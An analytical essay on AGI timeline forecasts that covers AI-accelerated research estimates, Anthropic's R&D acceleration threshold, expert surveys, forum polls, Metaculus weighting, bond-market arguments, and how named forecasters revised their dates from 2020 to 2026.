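Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The straight-line method extends recent progress at its current speed, with no further help from automation. It gives an earlier or a later date depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty about the inputs. The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December if the employees' reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speedup has happened since. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can drive runaway progress, which is one of the main points in dispute.

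The filtered model starts with the project's full model, which produces thousands of possible futures by drawing its uncertain inputs at random. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When the forecasters also required the speedup to be only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

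Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a measurement if the measurement is accurate and the model is sound. Here the model had given the result less than a 4% chance, so the surviving futures come from its extreme tail. They tend to be fast in other ways as well, and in the typical one AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. In studies by Kirgis and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, agents with public models did the engineering well but judged their own results poorly. That level of research taste is therefore hard to accept for the models they tested, though Anthropic's internal models may be better. Such an unlikely result could also mean that METR's estimate is too high or that the model has the wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and came to no firm conclusion. Their own forecasts are later than the filtered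 date of February, so they don't fully accept that date either.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than the table suggests, because most use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal figures, and an error in that data would move several of the dates together. The method most directly linked to what employees report about their own work gives the latest date.

All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A delay of about six weeks barely changes a 2027 forecast. If the whole industry paused for longer, the forecast would no longer apply, and we couldn't tell whether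 it had been right.

### Sixteen-minute tasks

If a superhuman researcher is a year away, AI should already be doing long pieces of research work inside the leading companies. Naam argues that it isn't, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, AI handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The task lengths estimated from ECI scores and METR's chart are roughly six hours, 41 times the Google figure, and nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

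METR and the AI Futures Project had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because METR times people who are new to a project. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's slow growth from June to October is widening the gap.

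The model's real improvement may be larger than the chart shows, because researchers choose which tasks to give an AI and probably give harder ones to a better model. A 16-minute task in October may therefore have been more difficult than one of the same length in June.

Naam's data also comes from different companies than METR's. Both could be right even about the same company, because an assistant that reliably does 16-minute tasks can save a lot of time for a researcher who checks each one. METR heard that Anthropic mostly uses AI this way. The charts from OpenAI and Google are therefore better evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 than against a current speedup of 1.5x or 2x.

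### Would the speedup sustain itself?

AI progress could double in speed and then settle at the new pace, which would not be an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to add more to research than the next improvement needs. Suppose an AI that is 10% better lets a company get 6% more research done, but the next 10% takes 9% more research. The feedback then fades unless the company adds people or chips. If the 6% and 9% were swapped, each improvement would arrive sooner than the last. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

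METR's later finding is consistent with that conclusion, because weak feedback can still produce a one-off speedup, but it makes the question more urgent. METR saw no major limits on algorithms, data or computation that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and thinks there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its view of those limits changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

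Anthropic's own position shifted over the same period. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already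 have crossed the threshold.

According to thezvi, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration in September, and estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Early in November, it warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to announce that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

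The two documents are compatible because the policy allows expected progress to count. But anyone who cites the prospectus as proof that AI has already doubled the pace of research is citing a forecast. The people who made it have excellent information and face legal consequences for misleading investors, but they also have a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

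In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR warned in the title of a post that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". A few measurements would still separate the competing explanations. The table compares the results expected if AI is causing a lasting doubling with those expected if the speedup is smaller, temporary or mostly due to other inputs.

| Measurement | Lasting doubling caused by AI | Smaller, temporary or other causes |
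|---|---|---|
| Gains on the public ECI by Anthropic's released models over the next year | nearly 30 points | 15 to 25 points |
| Growth in experiment computation since October 2025 | close to the old rate | much faster than before |
| Uplift in a randomised trial with the best internal models | about 6 or more | 3 or less |
| Success on a fixed set of real research tasks | horizon doubles every two or three months | horizon grows slowly |

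To check the first row, readers only have to wait, since Epoch scores new models as companies release them. A deliberate delay like Anthropic's would lower the gain for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, so a low score in 2027 would be harder to interpret than a high one.

A randomised trial would replace the Slack polls. Researchers would list their planned tasks, and a coin toss for each task would decide whether they could use AI on it. METR's earlier trial of this kind had trouble recruiting developers who were keen on AI, so the company would have to make participation part of the job. The trial should also cover choosing experiments and interpreting results, because a large uplift in coding alone would not show that AI is close to replacing a researcher. The table's figure of about 6 comes from Cotra's method with a speedup of 1.7, and would be lower if the computation used for experiments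 had grown a lot.

For the last row, a company would have to set aside a sample of real tasks and give the same ones to each new model. That would remove the problem of staff handing harder work to better models, though the company would have to keep the tasks out of the models' training data.

McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The most useful number to include would be the growth in computation used for experiments. Anthropic already has this figure and could publish it as a ratio without revealing the methods it wants to protect.

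## Reading forum polls, expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Someone without time to weigh trends, benchmarks and uplift estimates can instead look up what a group of people expects. Forum polls, surveys and forecasting platforms all produce a "consensus" year for AGI, and recent estimates range from 2028 to 2098. To judge such a year, we need to know who answered which question, when they answered, and how their answers were combined into one number.

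### Forum polls

In 2025, an EA Forum user ran three polls on the site, described in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*. In the first, voters chose the year by which they thought AI had an even chance of being able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do, and the median was 2035. The median for the Singularity, which voters could define in several ways, was 2038.5. The median was also 2035 in the third poll, on when the world would "get crazy".

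The AGI median of 2038.5 includes a half year because the poll offered only 21 options, including 2037 and 2040 but no year between them. Half of the voters must have chosen 2037 or earlier and the other half 2040 or later, so the median is the midpoint of those two years. The author thinks it would have been about 2034 if voters could have picked any year.

Some voters struggled with the format. The software labelled one person's vote for 2029 as "70% 2026". Another commenter gave AGI less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving by 2035 but had no idea how to choose a median year. He tried a random number generator twice and got 2158 and 2083. A poll that accepts only a median year can't properly record his view.

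The author suspects that people who work on AI were more likely to vote than other forum users, and that they expect AGI sooner. This is self-selection, in which people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. Suppose that a fifth of a forum's users work on AI but cast half of the votes, and that 70% of them expect AGI by 2035, compared with 35% of everyone else. Then 42% of all users expect AGI by 2035, but 52.5% of voters do, so the poll's median falls before 2035 while the median for all users falls after it. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people wouldn't correct this.

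*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large the effect of self-selection can be, though it asked about risk instead of dates. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Slight differences in wording and answer format, and advances in AI between the two surveys, may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also more likely to worry about it.

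In a LessWrong thread from August 2020, participants drew probability curves for when human-level AGI would arrive. The organisers weighted each curve by the votes it had received from readers and combined them into one with a median of 20 June 2047. Participants could read earlier answers, and one wrote that other commenters had strongly influenced his own. The combined curve does not show how differently participants reasoned. One gave a 25% chance that existing methods would lead to AGI, probably around 2029, and a 75% chance that it would take breakthroughs that could come at any time in the century.

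Users of r/singularity start a thread around each New Year to predict when AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity will arrive. These threads collect comments instead of votes, so they have no official median. Any median quoted from them depends on how someone chose to count answers like "late 2020s", jokes and people who posted twice. The threads can show what enthusiasts think, but people who join a forum about the Singularity are even less typical of the public than users of the EA Forum.

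### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys that start from a fixed list of people reduce self-selection, though people on the list can still decline. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders.

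The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and uses answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042.

| Edition | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation fully automatable |
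|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(For 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave 2059 for the first milestone.)

In surveys of researchers, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the surveys. The other 19 reflect a change in what researchers expect or in which researchers answered.

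Each of these years comes from an average across respondents and is not a typical respondent's answer. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then averages the curves. If three researchers gave a 95%, 45% and 10% chance of the milestone by 2042, the average would be 50%, although two of the three thought it more likely to come later. The team uses gamma distributions, which always rise to 100% eventually, so someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive is counted as expecting it very late.

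The 2023 survey also produced waits of 17 or 34 years depending on the form of the question, a difference more than three times as large as the move from 2047 to 2042. But the survey has used almost identical questions in every edition, so framing is a better reason to doubt the dates than to doubt that they moved.

Forecast dates also seem much less stable for distant milestones than for nearby ones. Between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved an average of only one year earlier, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a forecast for something five years away can't move thirteen years earlier. Even so, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank by about a third in a year when respondents only slightly changed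 their nearer-term forecasts.

Grace and colleagues also tried a less direct method, asking researchers how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own field had happened since they began working in it. Extending each researcher's estimate at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct question. This mildly supports the direct answer, but both numbers rely on the same people's sense of how much progress remains.

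### Who doesn't answer

For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, according to Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's EA Forum summary *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the 2023 survey and would probably have answered differently.

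AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this. Most people invited didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk as everyone else. But these checks mostly concern risk. Researchers who find all talk of AGI silly could ignore an invitation about "the future of AI progress" without knowing that the survey asked about extinction, which would skew the results towards earlier dates.

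The biases the team could measure either made the survey's forecast later or were small. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. The 2024 sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts used. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, a representative sample would give an earlier date.

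The delay before publication is a bigger problem for anyone using the 2042 date now, because respondents answered 21 months before the results came out. A September 2026 headline that researchers "now" expect human-level machines by 2042 was therefore based on opinions from before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 edition in early 2026 as the most recent large survey.

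AI Impacts has also published advice against quoting a median year alone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But this range combines answers about tasks with answers about occupations, so some of its width comes from the unexplained gap between the two sets of answers.

In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Some 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls early in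 the three-to-five-year range, around 2029.

That is 13 years before the AI Impacts date, but it doesn't show that researchers moved their forecasts by 13 years, because "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than every task and the Cybernews definition sets no limit on cost. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is enough to move the median into the "within two years" group.

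### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same group of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. Questioning the same people makes it easier to tell a real change of opinion from a change in who answered, which is difficult with the AI Impacts surveys.

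In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, both on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals, so an AI that could replace an average lawyer, accountant and programmer but not the best ones would not count as AGI. The panel made its forecasts before the release of GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they don't reflect either.

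Since most panelists must also agree that AGI has arrived, an expert who expects it in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to agree should answer 2045. This probably makes the medians later than the experts' own dates for AGI.

The institute itself has had trouble with this type of question. In 2025 it reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report after criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part. The two numbers can be very different. Someone who is sure that events will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call them "rapid" would answer 23%, while giving almost no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

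The two medians are only three years apart, which gives little reason to trust one group over the other. Superforecasters have good records in geopolitics, but Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

### How Metaculus calculates its median

Metaculus keeps its AGI questions open for years, and users can change their forecasts at any time. Many never return, so a simple average would contain a lot of old opinions. The site instead takes each user's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number n a weight in proportion to:

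> e^√n

It then averages the users' probability curves using these weights. The median is the date by which the average curve reaches 50%.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for "general" AI (about 1,900). Recent forecasts get more weight, which keeps the medians up to date but means that these totals overstate how many people determine them. If all 1,800 forecasts still count, the newest 57 or so have half of the total weight. A few dozen people who arrive after an exciting announcement can therefore move the median a long way, even if none of the earlier forecasters has changed their mind.

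The exact criteria also affect the dates, and neither date is a forecast of when AI will be able to do most cognitive work. The weak question requires AI to pass a Turing test of the type required for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition last held in 2019. Someone who thinks AI could already pass may still forecast 2028 to allow time for somebody to run a suitable test. The general question requires a robot to assemble a model car, so part of the four-year gap between the two medians may reflect expectations about robotics.

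Metaculus users are volunteers, so the site has the same self-selection problem as a forum. It does score forecasts when questions resolve, which gives users a reason to be accurate. But that reason is weak when the result may be six years away, and users can usually see the current median and copy it.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so economists have looked for evidence of their timelines in market prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the main argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The initials stand for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect to be far richer in fifteen years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Both beliefs should raise the real interest rate, which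 is the rate after inflation. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

> real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable as people get richer. If θ is 1, raising expected growth by one percentage point raises the interest rate by one point. Because long-term real rates were low when they wrote, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

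A rough example shows how much low interest rates can rule out. Suppose the real interest rate is 2% now and would jump to 10% in ten years if AI transformed the economy. The table shows the yearly return investors would require on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end, ignoring any premium for risk.

| Chance of transformation in ten years | Real yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
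| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 7.3% |

If investors were nearly certain of a transformation, the rise in real yields would be easy to see. But a 20% chance adds only 0.6 percentage points, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move yields that much. Long-term real yields in the United States rose by about one percentage point between the end of 2022 and 2025. In the example, a rise of that size would imply about a one-in-three chance of transformation, but higher central bank rates and growing public debt are simpler explanations.

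The argument is also about economic growth, not AGI itself. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only about 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. An investor who agreed with them could be certain of AGI by 2030 and still accept fairly low interest rates.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In the economists' simple model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or enormous abundance, were less likely than before.

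This is evidence against the idea that each new model in those years brought investors' timelines forward, but it doesn't show what those timelines were. Prices react only to surprises, so yields could fall after an impressive release if investors had expected an even better one. There were also few major releases in the two years, and other economic news came out in the same weeks. Neither study produces a median year for AGI, so writers who list one for "the markets" beside the Metaculus forecast have made it up.

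### Why thousands of predictions don't make a consensus

Some articles try to settle the question by pooling predictions from many sources. The technology research firm AIMultiple, for example, has advertised an analysis of "9,800 predictions". Such a number is easy to reach, since the four AI Impacts surveys had 5,448 respondents in total and the two Metaculus questions have about 3,700 forecasters between them, which already makes more than 9,100.

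That total would count many people more than once, since someone could answer several surveys and both Metaculus questions. It would also give an opinion from 2016 the same weight as one from 2026. And it would overstate how many people gave a date for the same event, because only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 received the question about high-level machine intelligence. A large sample reduces random error, but it does not correct for differences in definition or in who chose to answer.

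Agreement between sources can be just as misleading. The LessWrong thread of 2020, the researcher survey of 2023 and the superforecasters of 2026 all had a median of 2047, and Roodman's growth model gives the same year for infinite output. The match is a coincidence, since the first three groups were forecasting different milestones, when 2047 was 27, 24 and 21 years away, and Roodman's date isn't about AGI.

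Sarma and colleagues make a better argument from agreement. They treat the move towards earlier dates in surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The shared direction is informative because it holds for several definitions. But the methods are less independent than they appear, because the people behind them follow the same news and often read one another's forecasts.

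The table lists the medians in the order people gave them. The Cybernews year is an estimate based on that survey's ranges.

| Source | What has to arrive | Date asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong thread | Human-level AGI | August 2020 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
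| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation fully automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |
| EA Forum poll | AI able to do experts' intellectual tasks | 2025 | 2035 |
| EA Forum poll | Singularity, in one of several senses | 2025 | 2038.5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
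| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Modest Turing test, language and mathematics tests, an Atari game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Two-hour Turing test, expert questions, programming, robot assembly | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Cybernews survey | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks | October 2026 | about 2029 |

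## How forecasts moved with the news, 2020 to 2026

A list of medians doesn't show how much each one has moved. Between October 2021 and April 2022, Metaculus's date for general AI moved eleven years earlier. Two well-known forecasters at the AI Futures Project have changed direction twice since the start of 2025. Some of these moves followed new evidence about AI. Others had more to do with changes in who was forecasting, what they were forecasting or how journalists reported the forecasts.

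### Metaculus on general AI

The table follows the median for Metaculus's harder question, which requires a robot to assemble a model car. The last column lists prominent news from the months before, which may or may not have caused the change.

| Date of forecast | Median | Years away | News in the months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 2020 | 2032 | 12 | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | nothing obvious |
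| April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | a week of papers, including Google's PaLM |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 | nothing obvious |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | 10 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 7 | OpenAI's first reasoning models |
| Early 2026 | 2033 | 7 | GPT-5 and other releases of 2025 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 | better coding agents |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 | GPT-6 Astra |

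Forum users who looked at Metaculus's chart in April 2022 reported the figures for 2020 and 2021. The median of 2031 comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The news site TechBullion (2026) reported the median of 2033 for early 2026. The newest figure comes from Metaculus's own question list.

On these figures, the median forecast date moved fifteen years later after late 2020, but by July 2026 it had returned to where it started. The expected wait had halved only because six years had passed.

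Neither the rise in 2021 nor the turn that followed has a clear cause. One forum user wondered whether forecasters had grown impatient in 2021 because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. Commenting on Chris_Leong's March 2023 post, gwern pointed out that 2021 had been full of research showing that larger models worked better, which should have moved the forecast date earlier. He placed the turn around December 2021 and found nothing to explain it, since PaLM and similar results came months later. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month.

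The most recent move is easier to match with events. Between July and late October 2026, the median moved almost two years earlier, and the median for "weakly general" AI moved about one year earlier, to September 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in that period, but METR's assessment of Anthropic did not. In the October list, the inconsistency Christopher King noticed in 2023 is smaller but remains. General AI is now forecast 38 months after weakly general AI, but superintelligence only 28 months after weakly general AI.

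### Was AGI "50 years away" in 2020?

A popular account of this history starts with a much later forecast date. 80,000 Hours gives the 2020 forecast as "a median of 50 years away", and TechBullion describes a fall from 2070 to 2033. TechBullion also calls 2033 the "median expert estimate", although anyone can forecast on Metaculus.

The two starting dates seem to belong to the same question, which would make them incompatible. 80,000 Hours attributes its figure to the AGI question with four conditions, including robotics. That description matches the question whose median forum users read as 2032.

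80,000 Hours calls the 50 years a mean in its chart caption, which suggests another explanation. A small chance of a very late date can pull a mean decades above the median. For example, suppose a forecast follows a lognormal distribution, which is a smooth, skewed curve, and gives AGI a 10% chance within a year and a half, 50% within 12 years and 90% within 104 years. Its median is 12 years, but its mean is 50. This would reconcile the figures, but it is only a guess, since 80,000 Hours calls the figure a median in the article's main text. Until someone checks the original data, a chart that starts at 2070 is a poor basis for claims about how fast forecasts have shortened.

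Commenting on Chris_Leong's post, Gabe M fitted a straight line to the Metaculus medians and found that they were moving 5.5 years earlier each year. If that trend continued, the forecast date would meet the current date, and AGI would arrive, on 9 October 2025. In the data since the start of 2022 alone, the medians were moving 16 years earlier each year. Since the current date also advances by a year each year, a ten-year wait would shrink to zero in about seven months, and AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the same data also fitted one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat line, which gives no date for AGI.

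### One week in April 2022

During the drop in spring 2022, after a week of AI papers, a LessWrong user called on the effective altruism community to pull the "fire alarm" over short timelines. The user saw a more than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous" levels of capability in three to seven years, and wanted people to start persuading AI experts to support limits on the use of computing power.

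That was already a softer version. The original wording, preserved in a reply, was that it was "quite likely" that a fast takeoff had begun and that AGI was two to five years away. The edit changed the probability, the dates and the milestone. The author also admitted misusing "fast takeoff", which normally means that AI is rapidly improving itself.

When readers asked which evidence justified the alarm, the author suggested they consider what it would take to combine recent systems into an agent that could plan, but would not give details in case they helped someone build one. Even if the secrecy was justified, it left most readers unable to judge the argument. Others were not convinced that results in language would carry over to fields with little data, and two critics responded by offering to bet.

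On 10 April, within days of posting, the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and said it had been an attempt to express exasperation at the news. The author withdrew the call for a fire alarm but stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI, though the retraction is often remembered as covering the whole post.

Three years later, a commenter wrote that the post had been right and its critics wrong, adding that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction (it was almost eight months). The post was right that AI was about to become much more capable, but it's too early to say that its forecast came true. The three-to-seven-year window runs until April 2029, and the author never defined "extremely dangerous".

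Demonstrations do change some people's minds, by their own account. One commenter on the post, who works in machine learning, had once expected AGI in 60 to 90 years. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, led the commenter to cut this to 40 to 60 years. GPT-2 led to a further cut, to 15 to 30 years, and by April 2022 the commenter put an 80% probability on AGI arriving in the next 2 to 15 years. AlphaGo was little evidence about when machines would write or reason, but it gave the commenter a reason to reconsider an estimate based on how long it would take to copy a human brain in software.

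A new product can also make old evidence believable. An anonymous commenter on Chris_Leong's post acknowledged that insiders could have foreseen GPT-4 years earlier, but said the public had heard equally breathless claims about IBM's Watson and couldn't tell the difference until people could try GPT-4 themselves. A sudden change in forecasts after a release may therefore be a late reaction to years of earlier progress. These are individual accounts, and the idea that the same process moved Metaculus's median is still conjecture.

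### New forecasters on an old question

Soon after the fire-alarm post, Metaculus's median moved about six years earlier, to 2036. EA Forum users discussing the drop noticed that the number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and that about 60 of them had joined in the last few days. One user suspected that the panic on LessWrong had attracted people who already expected AGI soon.

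This is a serious possibility because Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than old ones. If the site used its present formula in 2022 and none of the original 284 forecasters had updated their forecasts, the 70 newcomers would have had about 87% of the total weight. That would have been enough to move the median by years without anyone changing their mind.

Newcomers arrived and the median fell, but we don't know whether the first caused the second. Finding out would require separating the newcomers' forecasts from earlier users' revisions. The median had returned to 2040 by October 2022, which is consistent with a burst of excitement causing part of the drop but doesn't prove it. Forecasters who joined after exciting news weren't necessarily wrong, and they may have understood the papers better than people who had answered in 2020 and never come back.

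### Following the same people

FutureSearch's chart of fifteen forecasters largely avoids this problem. Most of its entries are for named people who have published at least two dates, with a range around each, so a change in one person's date can't come from a change in who answered.

From 2023 to early 2025, most forecasters on the chart moved to earlier dates. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, was one of the exceptions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who published a new date moved earlier.

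This is good evidence that individuals changed their minds, and that the swings on Metaculus did not come only from new users. The timing is only approximate, because the chart rounds the dates of forecasts to four points, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". The unanimity in early 2026 also means less if people whose views hadn't changed saw no need to publish.

FutureSearch's author links the three periods to the companies making the news: forecasts moved earlier in the ChatGPT era, later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were prominent, and earlier again with Anthropic's advances. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the data in the chart.

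The author also points out that forecasters who expect to give an earlier date next month already have a reason to give it today, yet admits to feeling roughly this way about the next update. If many forecasters do, their published dates lag behind what they believe, and the next headline may only prompt them to publish what they already believed.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland, revision by revision

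Few people have documented their changes of mind as thoroughly as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median forecasts for the year AGI will arrive. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half they announced in April 2026.

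| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
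| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The biggest jump, a twenty-year shift in Kokotajlo's median during 2020, may partly reflect a change of definition. His medians for 2018 and early 2020 are reconstructed from the chances he gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which were 30% and then 40%. In November 2020, he gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. That is the point after which people can no longer change how AI turns out, and it could come before AGI. GPT-3, which appeared between the two 2020 forecasts, may also have influenced him. In 2023 he used a third definition, the ability to automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

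In 2021, Lifland was allowing for the possibility that people who work on AI safety are biased towards short timelines. By July 2022, he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, so he moved his median from 2060 to 2050. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved it to 2038 and then 2035, but he thinks GPT-4 contributed to the first change and spending time around people with shorter timelines contributed to the second. As far as we can trust his memory, the second change is direct evidence that forecasters influence one another.

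In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of a model that Lifland and a colleague were developing. But he suspected that he found the model convincing because of recent news, in particular a slowdown in gains from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In July, Lifland added two years to his forecast after correcting errors in their timelines model and learning of a finding that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By November, Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

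Early in 2026 both men shortened their timelines after having lengthened them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. New models had kept up the faster trend, and METR had updated its tests.

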